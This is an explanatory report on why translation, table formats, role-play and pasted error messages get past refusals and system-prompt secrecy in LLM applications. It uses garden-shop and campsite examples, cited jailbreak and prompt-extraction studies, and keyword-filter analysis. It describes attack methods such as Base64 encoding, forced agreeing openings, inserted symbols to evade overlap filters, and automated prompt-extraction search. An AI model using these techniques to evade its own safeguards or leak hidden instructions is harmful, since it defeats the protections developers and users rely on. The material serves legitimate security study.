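# How Translation, Formatting, Role-Play and Error Messages Get Past Refusals in LLM Applications

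## How an LLM application refuses and what it tries to protect

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and responds to text by producing new text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most people use one through an LLM application, a product that combines the model with instructions, filters, data and tools, such as a shop's customer-service chat, a travel planner or a coding assistant. The companies that run these applications want them to refuse some requests and to keep some text hidden from the user, usually the application's own instructions and sometimes a password or key included in them.

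Both aims often fail in the same way. A user asks plainly and gets a refusal, then asks for the same thing in another language, as a table, inside a story or through an error message, and gets it. Such a reframing changes the form of the request but not what is requested. Why it works depends on what the application does between receiving a message and returning a reply.

### One message from start to finish

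A hypothetical garden shop has a chat assistant on its website. The developer has written a page of instructions telling it to be polite, answer questions about plants and orders, take ten per cent off when a customer gives the discount word "marigold", and never tell anyone the word. A customer types a question about a late delivery.

1. An input check examines the message. It may be a keyword rule, which blocks text containing listed words, strings or patterns, or a guardrail, a separate check that is often a classifier model of its own.
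2. The application assembles the model's input. It puts the developer's hidden instructions, the system prompt, in front of the customer's message. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, compare the system prompt to the core logic of ordinary software and the model to a general-purpose engine that runs it.
3. The model begins to produce a reply from everything in front of it, which is its context.
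4. To find the parcel, the model writes a request to a tool, here a lookup in the shop's order database. The application runs the lookup and adds the result to the context, and the model carries on.
5. An output check goes over the draft reply.
6. The customer gets the reply, or a stock apology if a check has blocked it.

Many applications have fewer parts than this. Yang and colleagues note that the system prompt governs most of what an application does on OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe, two platforms where people publish their own assistants.

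### Three sources of refusal

A refusal in this chain can come from the model's refusal training, an instruction in the system prompt, or a guardrail or keyword rule outside the model. The customer usually can't tell which one caused the refusal, but the source matters because each works on different text.

Before the application exists, the company that makes the model trains it to decline certain requests. This refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to the whole context at run time, including the system prompt. But the company trained the model without knowing about the garden shop, and nothing about the word "marigold" marks it as dangerous. Here, training can at most give the model a general habit of keeping confidential instructions confidential.

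The instruction in the system prompt, by contrast, names exactly what to withhold. But it is only text in the same context as the customer's message, and the model draws on both when it picks each next token. No separate mechanism ensures that the developer's instruction takes priority.

Checks outside the model don't depend on the model following its instructions, but they often work with limited information. An input check that receives only the customer's message has neither the system prompt nor the result of the database lookup, so a question that refers to the secret without naming it looks harmless. An output check has the draft reply, but it has nothing to compare the reply with unless the developer also supplies the protected text. A keyword rule against "marigold" would catch replies that contain the word, but it would also flag harmless ones, since this is a garden shop and customers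 ask about marigolds.

### Text the model must read and must not repeat

An LLM application refuses requests for two kinds of output, harmful content and protected text. The model has to compose harmful content, such as working malware, and may do it badly, so even when a refusal fails, the user may get nothing useful. Protected text is already in the context, complete and correct, so the model only has to copy it to leak it.

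Protected text is also harder to withhold from the model, because the model must read it to follow it. A company worried about dangerous chemistry can try to keep the chemistry out of the training data, but the garden shop has to put "marigold" in the context for the model to recognise it when a customer types it. The word is therefore in front of the model during every conversation with the people who should not learn it. The shop could follow the usual design advice and move the discount word into ordinary code, but the instructions on how to behave have to stay where the model can read them.

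Yang and colleagues, who got more than 80% of 1,200 deployed applications to leak their system prompts, looked inside models for a cause. They studied attention, the step in which a model gives each earlier token a weight that sets how much it contributes to the next one. The model scores how well each earlier token matches the current position, and a function called the softmax turns the scores $s_i$ into weights that add up to 1:

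$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The exponential enlarges small leads in score. If one of two tokens scores 1 higher than the other, their weights are 73% and 27%, and if it scores 3 higher, they are 95% and 5%. In the attacks the paper analysed, the tokens of the attacker's question matched better than those of the instruction to keep the prompt secret, and the softmax widened the gap. Early in the reply, attention moved away from the instruction and towards the question. The paper calls this attention drift. It describes the drift as a root cause in one place and as "closely associated with successful attacks" in another. The second wording is safer because attention weights alone don't establish why a model complied. However, a defence the team built to pull attention back to the instruction protects about as well as the best earlier methods, which is some evidence for the stronger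 claim.

### OWASP's advice on system prompts

OWASP, a community project that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gave system prompt leakage its own entry in its 2025 list for LLM applications. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes the risk that a system prompt contains sensitive information that users were not meant to discover. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

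According to OWASP, the real danger lies in putting secrets such as a database password in the system prompt, or in relying on the model to check permissions such as which users may edit records, rather than in disclosure of the prompt's wording. In one of its examples, the prompt for a bank's chatbot gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker who learns the figure can try to exceed it, but will succeed only if the application relied on the model to enforce the limit. OWASP says critical controls need a deterministic, auditable process, which language models do not currently offer. It concedes that training a model not to reveal its prompt can be effective, though without any guarantee, and it prefers an independent check on the output to an instruction in the prompt.

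The entry adds that attackers can work out many of an application's rules without seeing their wording, by sending requests and watching the results. In the garden shop example, a customer who types one flower name after another will eventually get ten per cent off and so learn the discount word, even though the model never disclosed it.

Yang and colleagues disagree with OWASP about what counts as a loss. They treat the system prompt as intellectual property, and every leaked prompt in their study contained enough of the task's logic for someone to clone the application. Disclosure alone harms a business whose product is mostly a well-written prompt. OWASP's position better fits an application like the shop's, where the prompt is a means to something else.

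OWASP (2026) published the next edition on August 3, widening the entry and renaming it Hidden Context Exposure. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, explains that the entry now covers everything an application puts in the context that the user doesn't see, including tool descriptions and policy text fetched from other systems. The advice is also stricter, and developers should now assume that users can discover all of this hidden context. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, adds that hidden context should not be the only control for authorization or policy enforcement.

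### Jailbreak, prompt extraction and prompt injection

Writers on the subject use three names for attacks, often loosely. The three kinds of attack differ in who writes the input and what that person gains.

| Attack | Who writes the input | What the writer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Something the model's training taught it to refuse |
| Prompt extraction | The user | The system prompt |
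| Prompt injection | A third party, in a web page, email or file that the model reads | Influence over what the model does, such as a leak or an unwanted tool call |

A customer who gets the assistant to reveal the garden shop's instructions is carrying out prompt extraction. If a stranger puts instructions in a product review and the assistant reads and follows them, that is prompt injection, and the customer may be the victim.

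Some sources distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection differently than this report does, or treat one as a form of the other. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and SC Media reports that OWASP's definition covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects to equating the two. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application to join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. By his definition, the customer's extraction is also an injection. The narrower definition used here is useful because it distinguishes a user who attacks an application from an outsider who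 attacks its user.

### Four ways to ask for the discount word

Suppose the customer asks the garden shop's assistant for the discount word and it declines. Each of the four reframings is still an attempt to get the word, but changes something else about the request.

- Language: the customer writes in Welsh, or asks for the word's French equivalent.
- Format: the customer wants the instructions as a table, or the word with its letters in reverse.
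- Fiction: the customer asks for a short scene in which a shopkeeper trains a new assistant and mentions the word.
- Error message: the customer pastes in what looks like a fault report from the till, with a gap where the word belongs. A genuine fault can have the same effect, if the output check times out and the application sends the reply unchecked.

Translation, formatting and role-play can work just as well in a jailbreak, where the target is a forbidden topic instead of the word. The error message can also reach the model through a tool or a file, in which case it may be a prompt injection.

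### Attack success rate

Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result under a stated scoring rule. In its simplest form, which *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses, it is the number of jailbroken conversations divided by the number of all conversations. Many experiments allow several tries at each request, however, and then the formula becomes the one in Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*:

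$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some } t \le K_i \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

There are $n$ forbidden requests. The model's reply to request $q_i$ on try $t$ is $y_{it}$, and $K_i$ is the number of tries at that request, at most $K$. The judge $J$ is a person or program that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The bracket contributes 1 if any try at a request succeeded, so the figure is the share of requests with at least one success, and it rises with the number of tries. If each try independently has probability $p$ of working, the probability that at least one of $K$ tries works is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, that is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90 tries.

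Comparing two attacks can be misleading when one gets more tries than the other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine an experiment on Meta's Llama 2 in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The higher-scoring attack had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. The researchers also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any attack, 50 times each at a setting that makes replies highly variable, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

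An attack's measured success rate depends as much on the judge as on the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little text in the training data, such as Zulu and Guarani. A keyword judge, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack 144 successes out of 150, ranking it first of the eight. A language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 4, ranking it last. For at least one of the models, Vicuna, much of the gap arose because 31 of the 50 replies the team reviewed merely translated the request back into English. The keyword judge counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrase, even though they didn't answer the request.

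The study had no human labels to check the model judge against, so it doesn't establish that this judge is the accurate one. A third judge, a trained classifier, counted no successes for a fiction-based attack, while the language model counted 56 out of 150.

Judge error can even invent a difference between two equally vulnerable systems. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate an experiment should expect to measure is

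$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems truly fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of replies from each. One system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. The arithmetic requires a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first, against 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

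An experimenter who knows the exact protected text still can't score leaks reliably by searching for it. A judge that searches the garden shop assistant's replies for "marigold" will miss the word in French or spelled backwards, and it will record a leak whenever the assistant gives honest advice on planting marigolds.

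## Why refusals do not cover everything a model understands

The model behind the garden shop's assistant can read Welsh, fill in a table, continue a story and interpret a fault report because it learned from text that contains plenty of each. It later learned to refuse in a separate round of training with far fewer examples. The best-known explanation of why reframing works, from 2023, starts from that difference in coverage.

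### Two causes proposed in 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which refusal training fails.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can handle a kind of input that its refusal training never covered, so it responds as if it had no such training. One example is Base64, a standard way of writing any data in plain letters and digits, in which "marigold" becomes "bWFyaWdvbGQ=". GPT-4 was trained on enough Base64 from the internet to follow instructions written in it, but its refusal examples probably contained none.

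Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and declining harmful requests. Competing objectives occur when a prompt makes following instructions conflict with refusing. In one attack, the user told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model tends to obey because that instruction is harmless, and text that opens with agreement rarely turns into a refusal. In another, the user banned the words models usually use to refuse.

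The researchers tested 30 methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
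|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Reply must open with agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Reply must open with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual refusal words | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Several techniques combined | 94% | 81% |

For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Trying so many attacks makes success more likely, but on 317 new requests written by GPT-4, at least one of the three best attacks still worked 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

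These models are long out of date, so the comparisons between methods now matter more than the success rates. Requiring GPT-4 to open with a greeting instead of agreement removed most of the effect, as one would expect from competing objectives. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests and gave unclear replies to 91%, apparently because it couldn't read them. This fits mismatched generalisation, since an attacker can't exploit an ability that the model lacks.

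The success rate on GPT-4 fell from 34% to 9% when only the request was in Base64 and the reply was in plain English. Encoding the request was not enough to keep the higher rate, so unfamiliar input is probably only part of the cause. Wei and colleagues suggest that the words the model has already written also influence whether it refuses.

The paper's text reports a 0% success rate for all role-play attacks on Claude, although its results table lists one at 9%. The researchers cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. So companies can train a model to refuse a form of request once they know about it, but Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play format, and other attacks still worked.

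Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem. A larger model can read more kinds of input, so refusal training has more to cover. The conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards, not from the model's size. They acknowledge that they could confirm their account only indirectly, because neither company let outsiders inspect its models or training data.

### A test with combined techniques

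If refusal training covers known techniques one at a time, it may not cover combinations of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. OpenAI trained the model to rank system instructions above the user's and to reason about safety before answering.

The team combined three techniques. They asked the model for a table contrasting a good answer with a bad one, as if for teaching. They also gave it the role of an expert and told it to rate its own confidence in JSON, a structured data format. They used 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories such as phishing and malware.

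| Techniques | Categories in which the attack worked | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast table | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Contrast table and expert role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Expert role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Contrast table and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

Shida and colleagues describe this as a rise from 14.3% with individual methods to 71.4% with the combination, but their breakdown includes only one of the three techniques on its own. They define the success rate as the share of harmful replies, yet every figure is a multiple of one seventh, so they seem to have counted categories instead of replies. They don't explain how many of the ten prompts had to succeed for a category to count as a success.

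They think the extra tasks overload the model so that it fails to apply its rules. But they never measured load or tried an equally laborious task with no table, role or JSON. If overload were the cause, each extra burden should weaken the refusal further, but adding the expert role to the best pair had no further effect.

The older explanations account for the results about as well. Wei and colleagues had already listed unusual output formats such as JSON under mismatched generalisation, and a stated teaching purpose draws on the model's training to be helpful. The experiment is consistent with the 2023 account, but it is a weak test because it used only one model and its figures are coarse.

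### The refusal direction

Researchers can look inside models whose weights are public. For each token, every layer of such a model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers build on. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers.

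They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations just after the instruction, where the reply is about to begin. Then they averaged each set and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result $\mathbf{r}$ is the refusal direction. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate, and the team kept the one with the most control over refusal. The score of a new prompt with activation $\mathbf{x}$ is its projection onto that direction:

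$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{r}$, and the bottom is the length of $\mathbf{r}$. Many papers report the cosine similarity instead, which also divides by the length of $\mathbf{x}$ and so always lies between −1 and 1.

In a toy version, each activation has three numbers. Suppose the garden shop's model treats a request for the discount word like a harmful one. Requests of the kind it refuses average (5, 3, 2) and ordinary gardening questions average (1, 0, 2). The difference is $\mathbf{r}$ = (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. The two averages score 5.8 and 0.8, and we assume the model refuses any request that scores above 3.

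| Request | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount word, asked for plainly | (4, 2, 6) | (16 + 6) / 5 = 4.4 | Refusal |
| The same word, as an entry in a table | (2, 1, 6) | (8 + 3) / 5 = 2.2 | Answer |

The third number stands for the subject of the request and is 6 both times. It doesn't affect the score, because $\mathbf{r}$ has a zero in that place. The reframed request therefore scores below the threshold, while the model keeps all the information it needs to answer. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and a real model has no fixed threshold, only a stronger or weaker tendency to refuse.

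Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they examined, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. When they added the direction to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those too. One declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models answer harmful requests.

They also examined a string of odd characters that gets a small Qwen model to comply when an attacker appends it to a harmful request. The string lowered the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the string, which resembles the attention drift in prompt extraction. The team tested only one attack string on one model, and cautions that the direction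 might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

### The same question with and without a choice of letters

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested something close to the toy example. They gave the model 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, each in two forms. One form kept the four options and told the model to reply with a single letter. The other removed the options and left an open question.

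In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the open questions that the model refused most of the time had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The model almost never refused the multiple-choice form, and it chose the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open form as on questions it never refused.

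The instruction to give only a letter mattered more than the options themselves. With the options but without that instruction, the probability that the reply would begin like a refusal was about 0.5. Adding the instruction to either the system prompt or the user's message cut it to about 0.05. When the team disabled the ten attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that contributed most to producing the letter, the probability of a refusal-like opening rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had almost no effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, but most of the suppression remained even with these ten heads disabled.

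The idea of a threshold fits these measurements only roughly. Plainly harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.34, so the open questions that Llama usually refused were much closer to the harmless prompts than to the plainly harmful ones. In the other model, Qwen3 8B, the difference in cosine between the two forms was small and noisy, and disabling the heads didn't bring refusals back.

### Recognising harm without refusing

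Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request that a model may decline, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet pushing a model along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the balance between the two was much the same for every direction. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

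When the team suppressed the safety direction, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. Some refusals therefore depend on something other than that direction. None of the 11 kinds concerns an application's hidden instructions, so it remains open whether refusing to reveal the discount word depends on the same direction as refusing to help with a crime.

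*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a further challenge from Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models have one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it, and *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding. The harm direction shows at the last token of the request, while the refusal direction shows slightly later, at the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, which is relevant to reframing.

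Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak. Persona framing left the harm signal strong and lowered the refusal signal. Disguising the request as a programming task lowered both. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress refusal.

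The harm signal came back once the model was writing its reply, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and moderately for the code attack. The model had already begun to comply by then, and it continued to do so.

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then compared the model's average activations for the two sets. Under role-play, the difference between the sets stayed strong at the words of the request but shrank at the tokens just before the reply. Where they could compare the two outcomes, the remaining difference was smaller when role-play had overcome a refusal than when it had failed. Reversing some of these changes restored refusals, so the changes were at least part of the reason the model had complied.

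### The first words of a reply

A model can register harm halfway through an answer and still not stop. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, finding that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its reply and has little effect on what it does later.

To measure this, they took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared a safety-trained model with its untrained base version at each token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

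$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_k(v)\,\ln\frac{P_k(v)}{Q_k(v)}$$

Here $P_k(v)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to token $v$ at position $k$, given the request and the harmful answer up to that point, and $Q_k(v)$ is the base model's probability. Suppose there were only two possible continuations, and the trained model gave a refusal a probability of 95% while the base model gave it 5%. The divergence would be 2.65, compared with 0 if the two models agreed exactly. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest.

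Qi and colleagues then started the replies of base models, which had no safety training, with a short refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, so a few words were enough to produce most of the safe behaviour. Starting a safety-trained model's reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer had the opposite effect, raising the attack success rate from near zero to over 50%.

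According to the team, this happens because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to refuse once it has started giving a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse. When a model learns from scores on its own replies, if it always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the half-finished harmful answer that would get a bad score.

Most users of an application can't write the beginning of the assistant's reply, but they can ask for a reply that naturally begins some other way, such as with a column heading or a line of dialogue. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that this could have a similar effect, though they didn't test tables or stories. The compulsory opening in the 2023 experiment and the single letter in the multiple-choice study are both consistent with this inference.

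Safety training can also affect later parts of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained models on example replies that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal, and these models often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from training in stages. A measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under a standard method. The models trained in stages were also more resistant when an attacker wrote the start of the reply.

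Without extra training, models seem to recognize harm throughout a reply, but their ability to refuse does not extend that far. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes experiments that inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's reply partway through a reply. The activations at those markers separated harmful replies from harmless ones far better than the activations at the model's own words did, and the separation became clearer as the replies grew longer.

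### Predictions for the four reframings

If mismatched generalisation explains why translation gets past refusals, refusals should fail most in languages that the model reads well but that its refusal training barely covered. In a language the model hardly reads, the more likely result is a useless reply, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo is given Base64.

The explanations overlap most for formatting requests. The model may have seen few refusal examples that involve tables or JSON, the instruction to use the format competes with refusing, and the format may dictate the first words of the reply. Only the third explanation predicts a difference between formats, with requests that fix the opening of the reply working better than those that change only the end. None of these studies compared the two.

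If competing objectives explain why fictional framing works, a model should still register the harm in a fictional request but refuse less often. Chua's and Chowdhury's teams both found this pattern. The explanation is much less useful for predicting which models will comply. The same role-play prompt succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude, and Wei and colleagues afterwards attributed the difference to Anthropic's training.

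None of these experiments used error messages. A pasted error message might get past refusals because refusal training contains few of them, or because filling in a missing part of one looks like ordinary helpful work, but either explanation would be easy to make up after an attack had succeeded. These explanations don't apply when the output check times out and the application sends the reply anyway, because that failure is outside the model.

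Attacks are hard to sort by cause because one attack can fit several. Wei and colleagues put JSON under mismatched generalisation, but a demand for JSON is an instruction that competes with refusing, so it also fits their other cause, competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third cause, lack of robustness, for harmful requests that training covered too thinly, and a mixed class for attacks that exploit more than one cause. With four classes, almost any successful attack will fit somewhere. Outsiders also rarely know what a company's refusal training contained, so the success of an attack is often the only evidence that the training missed it.

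Internal measurements could provide a fairer test, because a researcher can record the refusal score before the model starts writing and then see whether it refuses. For the reworded prompts in Chua and colleagues' study, a prediction based on that score would have been wrong.

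## Why keyword rules fail

Developers rarely know where a model's refusal training has gaps, so many add their own rules, which they can read and test. The simplest is a keyword rule, which reliably finds listed strings. But developers want to catch a meaning, which people can express in many different strings.

### The password LANTERN

A hypothetical campsite's chat assistant has the gate password, LANTERN, and should give it only to guests with a booking. The developer adds an output rule that blocks any reply containing "lantern", in upper or lower case.

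Anyone who can get the assistant to put something between the letters gets past this rule. The word has seven letters and therefore six gaps. If each gap can hold a space, a hyphen, a full stop or nothing, there are four options per gap, which makes

$$4^6 - 1 = 4{,}095$$

altered spellings, leaving out the ordinary one with nothing in any gap. With a fourth separator there are 15,624. The developer doesn't have to list them, though. If the rule deletes everything that isn't a letter before it searches, all of these spellings turn back into LANTERN.

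Stripping non-letter characters restores a keyword only if those characters were inserted into it. If the keyword is "lantern", stripping turns "L4NTERN" into "LNTERN", which doesn't match, and leaves "lantren" unchanged. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship*, a theoretical paper on filtering, that misspelled words get past word filters and often keep their meaning.

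Stripping doesn't help against translations or descriptions. The rule blocks the French "lanterne" only because it happens to contain "lantern", while the German "Laterne" and the Welsh "llusern" get through. So does "a portable lamp with glass sides and a handle", which most people could identify in a guess or two.

This rule also blocks harmless replies, such as "The campsite shop rents out lanterns", just as a rule against "marigold" does in the garden shop. Stripping causes additional false alarms because it removes the spaces between words. "We plan tern walks on Saturdays" becomes "weplanternwalksonsaturdays", which contains "lantern".

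| Text in the reply | Plain search | Search after stripping | Gives the password away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANTERN | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| L-A N.T-E R-N | Sent | Blocked | Yes |
| L4NTERN | Sent | Sent | Yes |
| Laterne | Sent | Sent | Yes |
| A portable lamp with glass sides and a handle | Sent | Sent | Very nearly |
| The shop rents lanterns | Blocked | Blocked | No |
| We plan tern walks on Saturdays | Sent | Blocked | No |

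The rule can miss replies from which a guest could work out the password, and it can also block replies that don't give it away. The developer can make the rule block more replies by adding "Laterne", "lamp" and "light", but then the assistant can hardly discuss a campsite after dark. The blocks may also help a guest guess the password, since an apology every time lanterns come up is a clue.

### Rules on questions, rules on answers, and instructions

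The developer could apply the rule to the guest's message instead, but would then have to anticipate how people will ask. A rule that blocks messages containing "password" misses a guest who asks what to type at the gate, and it stops one who has forgotten the campsite's wifi password.

*PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that automatically searches for queries that make an application repeat its system prompt. The researchers tested it against a rule that blocked queries containing the word "Instructions". When they limited the search to queries without that word, the queries it found still recovered 65.7% of the system prompts exactly, about as many as before.

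A rule that checks the model's output doesn't depend on how the guest asked, and the developer can give it the secret to search for. But it has to match the secret in whatever form the guest requested.

Although a model can interpret a system prompt instruction such as "never reveal the password", the instruction can still work much like a keyword rule if the model has learned to refuse only the direct request. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing invented secrets and kept the 46 whose secrets all seven models withheld when asked directly. One example told the model not to reveal, repeat or refer to a key "in any form". Several models still disclosed such secrets when the researchers asked for the system prompt as a configuration file or in a similar format.

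The team also found that two requests with the same meaning often had different results, and that adding a single word could change the success rate considerably. These findings are consistent with refusals depending partly on phrasing. The seven models tested included GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 8B. The researchers deliberately left out models that reason at length before answering, which may behave differently.

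Instructions did little against Hui and colleagues' program either. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to ignore attempts to obtain its system prompt, the program still obtained the full text 90.6% of the time on one set of test prompts. The added sentence just became part of the text to copy. Putting the system prompt in quotation marks worked better, cutting the rate to 48.5%, apparently because the program had been trained only on prompts without quotation marks.

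### Searching replies for pieces of the system prompt

A system prompt may be hundreds of words long, so a filter that looks for a single keyword can miss leaks of the rest. Developers who want to keep the prompt secret can instead check each reply for overlap with the whole prompt. Two studies tested such filters on models that are now old.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the model's answer shared five consecutive tokens with the system prompt. They attacked each prompt with up to 105 queries, most of them GPT-4 paraphrases of five originals, and counted an attack as a success if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. The filter reduced the success rate to 0% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, because the queries relied on the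 model repeating its prompt word for word.

The researchers then changed the queries to ask for the text in an altered form that they could reverse afterwards. In one version they told the model to put a symbol between the words, and in the other they told it to shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The table gives success rates averaged over three collections of prompts.

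| Model | Original queries, no filter | Altered replies, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna 33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

Nearly all of the successes came from the symbols, since none of the three models could do the letter substitution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering will get harder as models improve, because a more capable model can produce more kinds of altered text. That fits the Base64 results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But three models are weak evidence for a trend, and these three differ in training as well as size. A filter that removed symbols before comparing would probably have stopped most of these leaks, as stripping does for LANTERN, but it would not have stopped a translation.

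Hui and colleagues tested a less strict filter on 50 real applications from the Poe platform whose system prompts were public. The filter deleted any sentence in the reply that was identical to one in the system prompt and sent the rest. Their attack program had the application add a prefix to every sentence so that none matched. The program recovered 68% of the prompts exactly without the filter and 30% with it. The filter reduced the recovery rate of four other attack methods to 0%.

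That 0% makes the filter look better than it was, because an exact-match score, like the filter, compares strings. The team also scored how close in meaning the recovered text was to the real prompt, with 1 being the closest. For Zhang and colleagues' queries, this score fell only from 0.77 to 0.67, while exact matches fell from 20% to none. For another method, it fell from 0.38 to 0.10, so the filter removed most of the meaning in some cases.

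Anyone building an overlap filter has to decide how much overlap to allow. Hui and colleagues chose whole sentences because ordinary replies share many single tokens with the system prompt without resembling it in meaning, and removing those tokens would ruin the replies. Zhang and colleagues' five-token limit is stricter than a whole-sentence limit but still misses short secrets. If the campsite's system prompt contains the sentence "The gate password is LANTERN", a reply of just the password is too short to trigger the filter.

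### Proofs that filtering has limits

Guardrails built on classifiers are meant to judge meaning instead of spelling, and a filter that did this would recognise "Laterne". Two theoretical papers examine whether any filter could be guaranteed to work.

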